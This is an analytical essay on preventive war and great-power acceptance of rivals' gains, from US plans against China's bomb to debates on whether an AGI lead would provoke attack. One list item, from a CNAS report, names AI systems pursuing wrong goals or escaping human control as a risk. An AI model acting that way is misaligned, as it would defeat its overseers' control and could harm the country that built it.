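American officials planned more seriously to stop China. Kennedy's security adviser McGeorge Bundy later dismissed the discussions as talk, but *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) shows from declassified documents that they went well beyond that. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Bundy told the head of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act.

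In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China sign a ban on nuclear tests. The forcible options were

- infiltration, sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, who ruled Taiwan;
- a naval blockade;
- a South Korean invasion of North Korea, to put pressure on China's border;
- conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants;
- one tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target.

In his covering memorandum, General Curtis LeMay called overt force unrealistic. China might retaliate, and threats were less useful because it could sign the treaty under pressure and then resume its work in secret. The Chiefs thought Soviet support might determine whether the result was a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender, but they doubted that Moscow would give it.

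Kennedy sounded out the Soviet Union about action against China's nuclear programme anyway. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May. In July W. Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, had instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Kennedy was even willing to discuss dropping a planned NATO missile fleet, which Moscow opposed because it would give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, since those who lacked them shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson think that he also could not risk discussing action against another communist country, however bad their relations had become.

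The United States continued to plan for an attack on China's nuclear plants without the Soviet Union. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men that far inland without being shot down. He wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that he had approved in 1961. The United States and Taiwan set up a group to study the idea. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the plants.

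Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, made the main argument for restraint. In a study of October 1963, he concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia. China's leaders had every reason to stay cautious, he argued, because American forces could hit China and it could not hit the United States. According to the National Security Archive, he recognised that the bomb would have direct military value to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory. He expected trouble mainly from frightened neighbours and recommended reassuring them.

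In April 1964 Johnson compared four ways to attack China's nuclear plants: American bombing, bombing by Taiwan, sabotage by agents already in China, and a raid by about 100 Nationalist commandos dropped from the air. American bombers would have to fly too many missions, Taiwan lacked the aircraft, and the United States lacked the agents for sabotage. The commandos could damage a plant but not destroy it. Even a successful attack would delay China's program by only perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. But an attack would remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. Johnson thought a covert raid was the most politically feasible form of attack, but he preferred to reserve it for a response to open Chinese aggression.

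He was more right about the intelligence than he knew. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and thought they had found the reactor at Baotou. They believed the uranium plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule. But Baotou had no such reactor, and Lanzhou had been producing bomb-grade uranium since January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the source of the bomb's uranium untouched.

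On 15 September 1964 the secretaries of state and defence, Bundy and the head of the CIA decided it was better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". President Johnson agreed the same day. They kept open the possibility of an attack if war broke out, and of joint action with Moscow. Ten days later Bundy again raised joint action with the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. China exploded one on 16 October.

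The documents support a weaker claim than The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), which gives Robert Johnson's work the credit. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, liked the study and sent the president a short summary, but Burr and Richelson found no evidence that the president read the full analysis of military action. The president was also running for re-election as the peace candidate and trying to keep the Vietnam War from turning into a war with China. The Soviet refusal mattered at least as much as the study, because without it the main argument against acting alone would not have applied.

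After China's test, the United States gave up on using force against the Chinese nuclear programme but still used trade controls to deny it advanced products. In 1965 Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, and other navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China turned out to be many years from having one. In 1969 the American and Soviet positions were reversed. During the Soviet Union's border fighting with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and this time the United States declined to help.

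### Parity on paper

The Soviet Union built missiles rapidly after the Cuban crisis, while the United States stopped adding launchers in 1967. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs. On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend two areas, its capital and one missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The other agreement, an interim one, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

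| Launchers under the interim agreement | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs, operational or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine missiles allowed, if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |

The United States accepted fewer launchers partly because launchers were a poor measure of strength. The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, or limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The Pentagon had been deploying missiles that could each hit several targets since 1970, and in 1972 the United States had about 5,700 warheads on its missiles and bombers, against about 2,500 for the Soviet Union. The United States also gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, because the Pentagon had no new missile ready before the late 1970s,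 while the Soviet Union was adding 200 or more launchers a year.

More weapons would also have added little destructive power. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), the Pentagon analysts Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads exploding over Soviet cities would kill 30 per cent of the population and destroy 76 per cent of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise these figures only to 39 and 77 per cent. The Soviet Union could do similar damage in return. Each country had a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, and each could overwhelm the other's missile defences because adding warheads cost less than adding interceptors. Nixon also lacked support at home. In August 1969 the Senate came so close to blocking his missile defence system that the vice-president had to cast a vote to save it. Trading the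 system away was a good bargain because Congress might soon have cancelled it.

SALT also avoided the dispute that had defeated the Baruch Plan. Neither side had to disarm first, and each could count the other's silos and submarines with satellites. The agreements relied on these "national technical means" and forbade interference with them, so no inspector had to enter Soviet territory.

Others think the United States never settled for equality. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) follows nuclear strategy and arms control from Truman to George H. W. Bush and concludes that Washington continuously sought superiority. The United States worked hard on missile accuracy, which gives this reading some support, because a country could obey the freeze on launchers and still improve its ability to destroy the other's missiles before launch. A warhead's power to destroy a hardened silo grows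 roughly with its explosive yield to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of its miss distance, so halving the miss distance helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, backed the SALT agreements only in return for funding for a new submarine and a new bomber. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any later treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme, and in 2002 George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty.

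Both readings can be true. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union could destroy it and planned on that basis for decades, but it kept looking for a way out of that vulnerability. It signed a treaty on parity while funding efforts to gain superiority, so it accepted parity in the short run without promising to maintain it. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither theory nor history has fully explained important American choices about nuclear weapons, and this combination of choices is a fair example.

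### When states attack nuclear programmes

American restraint might have been peculiar to a few presidents. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) looked for a general pattern. They collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official had authorised it, argued for it in private, or asked another government to help. They then tested statistically how these cases differed from others.

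Attacks on nuclear facilities have been rare outside wars. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, starting with British and American raids on a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear research. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also names six pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking a non-nuclear rival but held back, not counting Iran, which was still an open case. They include Egypt and Israel in 1967, India and Pakistan in the 1980s, and the United States and North Korea in 1994. The true number is probably higher, since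 historians learn of such plans only when archives open. For example, American documents on China became public only in the late 1980s.

Governments were much more likely to consider attacking a dictatorship than a democracy, and they seldom attacked unless the two countries had fought before. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimate the effect of past violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Other researchers reran the original data and code and got the same result. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict clearly raises the risk, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

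It is harder to accept the finding that neither fear of retaliation nor fear of foreign condemnation seems to deter attackers, since LeMay and Robert Johnson worried about both. Fuhrmann himself writes in his later survey that the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because it thought the military toll would be too high. The finding may reflect how hard such fears are to measure. A statistical study can include a country's military strength, but not a general's estimate of how many bombers a raid would take. China also fits both predictors, as a dictatorship that had fought the United States in Korea, yet the United States did not attack it. The predictors are better for identifying which programmes alarm a government than which ones it will bomb.

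In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear program was less likely than the press suggested, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States and had spread its nuclear plants over many sites. Israel and the United States bombed those plants in June 2025. By then Israel and Iran had exchanged direct missile attacks twice, in April and October 2024, so the theory that past violence makes such an attack more likely held up better than the forecast.

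A rival's relative strength also matters. *Unfair Fights*, which extends the bargaining models of war, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state is much weaker, and finds no special danger as it reaches parity. This is hard to reconcile with power transition theory, which expects war to be most likely near parity. The finding fits the record, since Israel bombed Iraq and Syria while the United States signed treaties with the Soviet Union. China in 1964 is an exception. It was weak enough for the United States to attack, but too large for an attack to end its nuclear program.

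### Acceptance by default

Timing explains much of how governments came to accept rivals' nuclear weapons without formally deciding to. Robison finds that the risk of attack rises as a country gets closer to a nuclear weapon and falls sharply once it has one. A leading power therefore has a limited period in which to act, and if it keeps postponing the decision, it ends up accepting the weapon. Truman never decided to let the Soviet Union have the bomb. The Soviet test surprised him, and the United States did not reject preventive war in an official paper until 1950, after the first chance to act had passed. In 1964 President Johnson did make a decision about China, but it ruled out only an unprovoked attack.

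North Korea's case followed much the same course. William Perry, the defence secretary in 1994, later said that the American government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis that year but later collapsed. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and an ICBM in 2017, and American governments kept demanding that it disarm.

A government that has accepted a weapon in this way has promised nothing, so it can keep up trade controls, build missile defences and reconsider an attack if war breaks out. It also avoids telling its allies and voters that it has given up. The rival cannot know how long the restraint will last, so it has good reason to keep building. The Soviet Union got written limits only after it had enough missiles to make an attack hopeless, and the United States has never signed a comparable agreement with China.

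## What separates acceptance from resistance

Neither fear of decline nor technological upheaval can explain why governments accept some rivals' gains and resist others'. In 1901 Britain gave the United States a free hand to build a canal across Central America, but a few years later it strained its budget to stay ahead of Germany at sea. The United States let China test an atomic bomb in 1964, while Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. All three governments feared what a stronger rival might do, whether they accepted its gains or resisted them. The four rivalries that Lynch and Hoffman compare all took place while new technologies were transforming the world economy, yet only the Anglo-American one avoided war.

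### Bargains, first moves and justifications

According to a review in E-International Relations, the political scientist T. V. Paul and his co-authors define accommodation as a process in which an established power and a rising one adapt to each other, accept each other, and end or greatly reduce their hostility. *Great power accommodation and the processes of international politics*, the closing chapter of their 2016 book, attributes success and failure to particular conflicts of interest and to how well governments bargain over them. A leading power may therefore give way over a border but resist over a trade route, depending on what each side can offer.

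Few historical cases meet this definition. The United States and the Soviet Union signed missile agreements in 1972 without ending their hostility. Paul (2018) notes that most other examples came out of wars. The victors of 1945 made room for Germany and Japan only after defeating them, and only as secondary allies. Even the Anglo-American case is open to doubt, because *Seizing the day or passing the baton?* (Zeren and Hall, 2016) argues that the United States pushed its way into the British order.

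Kupchan (2010), in *How Enemies Become Friends*, focuses more on the order of events. He thinks reconciliation begins when a state too weak to oppose all its rivals makes a one-sided concession to one of them. In the account by ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, both states then begin to show restraint, their societies mix more, and politicians finally start to describe the old enemy as a friend. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, people came to regard an Anglo-American war as fratricide eleven years after Britain's concession over Venezuela.

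Kupchan disagrees with Stephen Rock, who argued in 1989 that states can reconcile only if their political systems are similar, and that complementary economies help. Kupchan's cases suggest that similar systems are unnecessary. He thinks democracy and trade may consolidate a peace but cannot start one. Times Higher Education's *How Enemies Become Friends* adds that the stronger power has to move first. But at the end of the Cold War, Gorbachev made the first big concessions from the weaker side. Kupchan also leaves out peace that rests on deterrence, coercion or occupation, so his cases show how acceptance can grow into friendship but offer less evidence about how a state comes to tolerate a rival it still fears.

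Goddard (2018) argues in *When Right Makes Might* that leading powers pay attention to the reasons a rival gives for its actions because they do not know what it wants. The rival's weapons and conquests seldom settle the matter, since the same invasion can look like self-defence or the first step towards something much bigger. When Prussia moved against two Danish-ruled duchies in 1864, its leader, Otto von Bismarck, used arguments that appealed to conservative monarchies and to German nationalists. Austria joined the invasion, and Britain and Russia did not intervene.

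Goddard expects a leading power to accept a challenger most readily when the challenger can speak convincingly to several audiences at once and the leading power worries that the international rules it relies on are weak. If a challenger openly rejects those rules, a worried leading power will resist even when the challenger is not a major military threat.

Goddard's evidence is mixed. Britain made concessions to Hitler while he was demanding self-determination for Germans, and Goddard dates the change in British policy to late 1938, when Hitler dropped that language. But Britain did not guarantee Poland until March 1939, after German troops had occupied Prague, so the occupation may have mattered as much as the change in his rhetoric. Japan fits the theory less well. Goddard classes it as a challenger with a narrow appeal in 1905–17 and again in 1920–31, which should have led the United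 States to contain it, yet she describes American policy in both periods as accommodation.

### What the rival will do with its lead

A leading power also has to guess how the rival will treat it after the change. Shifrinson's *Partnership or Predation?* argues that a rising state supports a declining one that can help it against other threats, and preys on one that cannot. Defence-in-Depth's *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations* (2018) explains that supporting a state of little use wastes resources and may preserve a state that still wants to block the rising one. The rising state will try to push a militarily weak state out of the ranks of the great powers quickly, but will wear down a well-armed one more slowly.

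Powell's bargaining model leaves open when a rival would offer generous terms after overtaking the leader. Shifrinson fills this gap by arguing that a rising state has a reason to be generous to the old leader if it has another dangerous enemy, but not if the old leader is its only serious rival.

Shifrinson claims that his theory explains Britain's decline after 1945 and the Soviet Union's in the 1980s better than trade or ideology does. Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, questions how he classifies the evidence. Shifrinson treats Stalin's restraint of communist parties in western Europe as support for Britain. Larson replies that Stalin probably restrained them in exchange for British tolerance of Soviet control in Poland, and that he also wanted a share of Italy's former colonies and a base on the Turkish Straits, both against British interests.

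Accounts of the Soviet decline also differ. Shifrinson thinks the United States hurried German unification in 1990 to weaken the Soviet Union, whereas two officials of the time, Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, later wrote that Washington wanted Gorbachev to succeed. Scholars with access to archives disagree about whether a rising state was helping its rival or preying on it, and a government deciding at the time knows much less than they do.

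*Hedging for Better Bets* models one way for a declining state to learn whether a rising rival is friendly. A hostile rival gains most from pretending to be friendly if the declining state drops its guard in response. Limited containment reduces that gain, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. Preventive war then makes sense only when the declining state knows that the two sides' aims conflict. Moderate resistance early on can therefore lead to acceptance.

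### Seeing the rival's programme

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro distinguish economic growth from military programmes, which a government chooses to start. If the leading power can see that choice perfectly, its threat to attack deters the rival from starting, and there is no war. If the rival can hide the programme, it may hope to finish a weapon before anyone can react. The leading power knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

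A simplified example shows why attacks on suspicion often hit the wrong target. Suppose the leading power would lose 10 units if its rival finished a weapon, and 2 if it launched an attack that reliably prevented this. It does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above 2/10, or 20 per cent. The rival would build if the leading power never attacked on suspicion, but would not build if it always did. In equilibrium, the rival builds just often enough to keep the suspicion at 20 per cent, so four out of five attacks on suspicion alone hit a country that is building nothing. If the leading power lost 8 units by attacking, only one in five attacks would be a mistake. Attacks on innocent states are therefore more likely when preventive war is effective and the leading power loses little by it. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of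 Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

Uncertainty can also keep the peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift in future. If they have to estimate it from past and present strength, they go to war less often than the standard models predict. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A leading power has a reason to wait if it can see its rival growing but doesn't know how far the growth will go, whereas suspecting a secret weapon gives it a reason to act quickly.

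### Seven conditions

These explanations, together with the bargaining models, suggest seven conditions that should make acceptance more likely.

- A gradual shift: between one opportunity to fight and the next, the rival gains less than the two sides would save by avoiding war.
- A visible programme: the leading power knows what the rival has and roughly when more will be ready.
- A costly war: the leading power expects heavy losses even if it wins.
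- A common enemy: a third state threatens both, so each is useful to the other.
- Compatible aims: the leading power believes that its rival, once ahead, would leave its main interests alone.
- A way to share gains: the two can trade, limit weapons or settle territory on terms that both can check.
- No workable denial: neither export controls nor a limited strike would hold the rival back for long.

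The table applies them to twelve decisions, including some by declining or regional powers that did not lead the world. The marks are judgements about what each government could have known at the time. "Disputed" means that officials or historians disagree, or that the evidence is mixed.

| Decision | Gradual shift | Visible programme | Costly war | Common enemy | Compatible aims | Way to share gains | No workable denial |
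|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain gives way to the United States, 1895–1903 | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Present |
| Soviet Union retreats, 1985–91 | Disputed | Present | Present | Absent | Disputed | Present | Present |
| United States signs missile limits, 1972 | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Disputed | Present | Present |
| United States lets China test a bomb, 1964 | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
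| United States does not stop the Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disputed |
| Britain waits, then outbuilds France, 1858–64 | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Present |
| Britain outbuilds Germany, 1898–1912 | Present | Disputed | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
| United States presses Japan over chips, 1986–87 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Disputed |
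| United States cuts off Huawei, 2019–20 | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Germany risks war over Russia's growth, 1914 | Absent | Present | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Israel bombs Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| United States invades Iraq, 2003 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disputed |

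The losses a government expected from war fit the pattern of attacks best. Governments did not attack in the eight cases where they expected heavy losses, and did attack in the two where they expected light ones. Of the two disputed cases, one led to an attack and the other did not. The closest comparison is between American policy on the Soviet bomb and on Iraq in 2003, because their marks in the table differ only on expected losses. But the table leaves out that the United States had already fought Iraq in 1991, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Americans much readier to use force.

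The prospect of a highly damaging war prevents an attack, but it doesn't make a government accept its rival's lead. In those eight cases, responses ranged from conceding a canal to cutting off a company's supply of chips. Governments made a deal or a large concession in all four cases where war would have been highly damaging and there was a clear way to share the gains. The two governments that had a workable way to deny the technology, the United States against Huawei and Israel against Iraq, both used it.

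Knowing what a rival was building had less consistent effects than one might expect from Debs and Monteiro's model. It reassured Britain in the ironclad race but alarmed Germany in 1914. Such knowledge reassures a leading power only if that power can catch up or deter the rival from continuing.

### Conditions the cases cannot separate

Compatible aims and a way to share gains appear together throughout the table. No case has one clearly present and the other clearly absent, so the table cannot show whether Britain's trust in the United States made a bargain possible or came from the prospect of one. The marks for sharing gains are also partly circular. An agreement proves that a deal was possible, but failed talks do not rule one out. Better terms might have saved the 1912 talks between Britain and Germany, for example.

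The effect of a common enemy is just as hard to isolate. The rivals clearly shared one only in the chip dispute, when the United States and Japan both feared the Soviet Union, but those two countries also had compatible aims, plenty of trade and elected governments. Similarly, political likeness and the German threat could each explain Britain's withdrawal from its bases in the Americas after 1900.

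A common enemy can win a rival considerable tolerance without political likeness. From 1941 to 1945 the United States and Britain shared an enemy with Stalin, whose government was nothing like theirs. They sent him tanks and aircraft but kept the atomic bomb project secret from him. From 1971 President Nixon courted China as a partner against the Soviet Union, and his successors relaxed export controls for it, although it was still a communist dictatorship. The common enemy may not be the only reason for this tolerance, because China already had nuclear weapons by 1971, which made attacking it more dangerous. Political likeness is not enough to make a state share its most valuable technology, since the United States refused to share nuclear secrets with Britain after 1946.

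A finished nuclear weapon shifts power quickly and also makes its owner dangerous to attack. A rival government can foresee a large shift in power and still expect an attack to carry fairly low risk only while the weapon is unfinished, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

### Few cases, selection and hindsight

Seven conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of these. Adding cases from existing studies is of limited help because their lists differ so much. Goddard's list of seven rising powers since 1815, for example, omits both Germany before 1914 and the United States around 1900, the two rivals that other scholars compare most often.

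A list of only the rivals that came close to catching up also understates how often leading powers resist successfully, because it omits the cases in which threats worked best. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a visible threat of attack stops some states from ever starting a weapons programme, so they never appear on the list. Pressure from an ally can have the same effect. Taiwan gave up secret nuclear weapons work in 1988 because the United States insisted, but few studies of rising powers would count that pressure as resistance to a rival's lead.

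Hindsight affects judgements of a rival's aims most. American aims around 1900 now seem to have posed no threat to Britain because the two countries later fought two world wars on the same side, but as late as 1927 Churchill thought an Anglo-American war was possible. Until shortly before the Second World War, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, thought Hitler's aims were limited. In a fair test, researchers would judge a rival's aims only from documents written before the leading power decided whether to accept the rival's lead, ideally without knowing what it decided.

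It would also help to compare how one government treated several rivals at once. By 1907 Britain had reached a settlement or alliance with every major rival except Germany, and comparing those negotiations could show what set Germany apart.

Researchers could get many more cases by studying leads in single technologies. The same two states often compete in several at once, and comparing those technologies holds constant the states' political systems and most of their other enemies. American policy on Huawei and on Chinese batteries is an imperfect example, because a telephone network offers more opportunities for spying than a battery does. Similar comparisons involving jet engines, satellites or machine tools could show whether governments usually deny a rival its lead when they can and tolerate it when they cannot.

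## Whether an AI lead would be decisive enough to provoke an attack

Most leads in a single technology are too small, or end too soon, to be worth a war. Some writers on AI think AGI would be different because it could give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in *Superintelligence* (2014). A country that saw a rival about to gain such an advantage could not expect tolerable peace terms later, and in the standard model of preventive war that is the strongest reason to fight now.

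The argument that an AI lead would be decisive has four steps: AI speeds up AI research, a small lead therefore grows, the leader uses it to build weapons or defences that defeat nuclear retaliation, and its rivals cannot catch up in time. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent a step, the total is about 6 per cent. Even a 6 per cent chance of losing its independence could frighten a government.

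### How a small lead might grow

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a loop in which AI helps engineers to build better AI, which then helps more with the next generation. AI could also improve chips and the factories that make them. They think AI coding agents may already have started this process. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half the experts thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would then become more than ten times faster within five years. These experts specialise in AI, though, and the speed of technological progress also depends on laboratories and factories.

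The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that good ideas get harder to find and that the slowest steps in a process limit its overall speed. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of research work instantly, while the remaining tenth, such as running experiments on scarce chips, took as long as before. Research would then be ten times as fast. If AI could do only half the work, research would be twice as fast, no matter how capable the AI became.

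Security specialists also disagree widely about the timing. Their forecasts are decades apart in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the American research organisation RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away.

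If progress accelerates equally in two countries, a six-month lead stays the same length but contains more progress. At ten times the normal speed, six months would contain five years of ordinary progress, and two years would contain twenty. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with technology perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed its army with few losses. On these figures, the leader would need both tenfold acceleration and a lead of two or three years to gain a similar advantage. American models are currently only months ahead of Chinese ones.

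A twenty-year lead in the laboratory would not give a country an equal lead in military power. James Fearon, who wrote the standard account of why bargaining fails, argues in his chapter of the RAND collection that people would still have to build factories for an AGI's inventions and reorganise armed forces around them. Even if an AGI designed a brilliant drone swarm, officials and officers would have to make thousands of small decisions before anyone could use it in battle. They would disagree about many of those decisions and hide information from one another. Ding makes much the same point about general-purpose technologies. Robots that could build factories quickly would weaken the argument.

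### Nuclear retaliation

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so its defeat is a poor guide to a war between the United States and China. Fearon argues that AGI would not remove the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. To remove it, AGI would have to give one country either the ability to destroy the other's whole arsenal in a first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real target. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators can test it and learn from mistakes. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds that a first strike would succeed, because its simulations would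 rest on assumptions never tested in the real world.

An attacker that is very likely to destroy each weapon may still fail to destroy them all. If a country has 200 warheads and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying every warhead. At 99.9 per cent per warhead, the chance rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of losing a city. Decoys make the attacker's task harder. On this point, Fearon draws on Edward Geist's argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that a defender can add enough decoys and other deceptions to overwhelm any computer that tries to combine the data from an attacker's sensors.

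This arithmetic favours the defender because it treats each warhead's survival as independent, but a cyberattack on the command system might disable all the warheads at once. Fearon replies that governments already separate much of this equipment from outside networks and could do so more thoroughly. He also expects damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender repaired its communications.

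A missile defence would have to stop hypersonic weapons and warheads in partial orbit, both of which can change course unpredictably. A country that lost confidence in its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide bombs on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon concedes that a country would have no defence against an AGI that could control people's minds on a large scale, but he considers such godlike powers fanciful.

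If Fearon is right, even a country that AGI had made immensely rich could not safely invade a poor one that had a few well-hidden nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population, yet the United States, despite its superiority, has neither removed North Korea's government nor stopped its weapons programme. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, so a weaker state that cares more about the stakes can win.

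Fearon is persuasive about conquest but less reassuring about smaller gains. He accepts that the first army to exploit AGI might seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. His argument also depends on the threatened country having time to respond. New submarines would not help if they arrived after the strike, and people who believe in a decisive advantage worry specifically about a sudden jump in AI. However, a government can build decoys and isolate its command systems before anyone has AGI. Some other countermeasures would themselves be dangerous, especially hiding bombs in a rival's cities.

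### Catching up and turning AGI into power

The leader would also have to stay ahead long enough to use its advantage. Brundage doubts that American companies can stop a capable foreign government from stealing their models, and cites a 2024 RAND study that found the companies were years away from reliable protection. A government that stole a model would still need chips to run and adapt it, so Brundage expects a shortage of computing power to slow followers more than ignorance of the leader's methods would.

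Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones too close together for any of them to exploit a lead. They add that a leader unsure how far ahead it was, or for how long, would have less reason to take drastic action. Their forecast depends on the pace of progress as well as the size of the gap. If AI advanced at ten times its normal speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress.

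A country that did stay ahead might still gain less power than it expected. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, develops this point in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). AGI would have to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail to. Stokes identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

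- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over what people around the world read, see and hear;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale failures in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals or escape human control;
- political effects that follow from AGI's arrival.

Only new military capabilities directly affect nuclear retaliation. A loss of control could hurt the country that built AGI first as much as anyone. The political effects could also weaken that country, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion society against the disruption. Being first could therefore be a burden as well as an advantage, and a rival should consider this before risking a war to prevent another country from getting there first.

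Stokes also divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The phases will be hard to tell apart if AGI develops gradually or if outsiders cannot see it arrive. A government that planned to stop its rival at the last moment might then miss that moment or act years too early.

### Who would attack

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask what the political consequences would be if AGI did transform the balance of power. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, including its size, speed and duration; how well different kinds of attack would work; what the attacker could lose; and whether leaders think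 a later conflict is inevitable. Conflict here includes extreme demands from a stronger rival as well as war.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these gains to come quickly and to last for the country that gets AGI first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a trailing country can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack. Burdette and Demelash still think war is unlikely in absolute terms.

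*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes, as its earlier version did, that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader would know from experience what AGI could do, while a country without it would have to rely on a forecast. The leader could also use AGI to plan and carry out the attack. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49, when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because it was not sure of winning.

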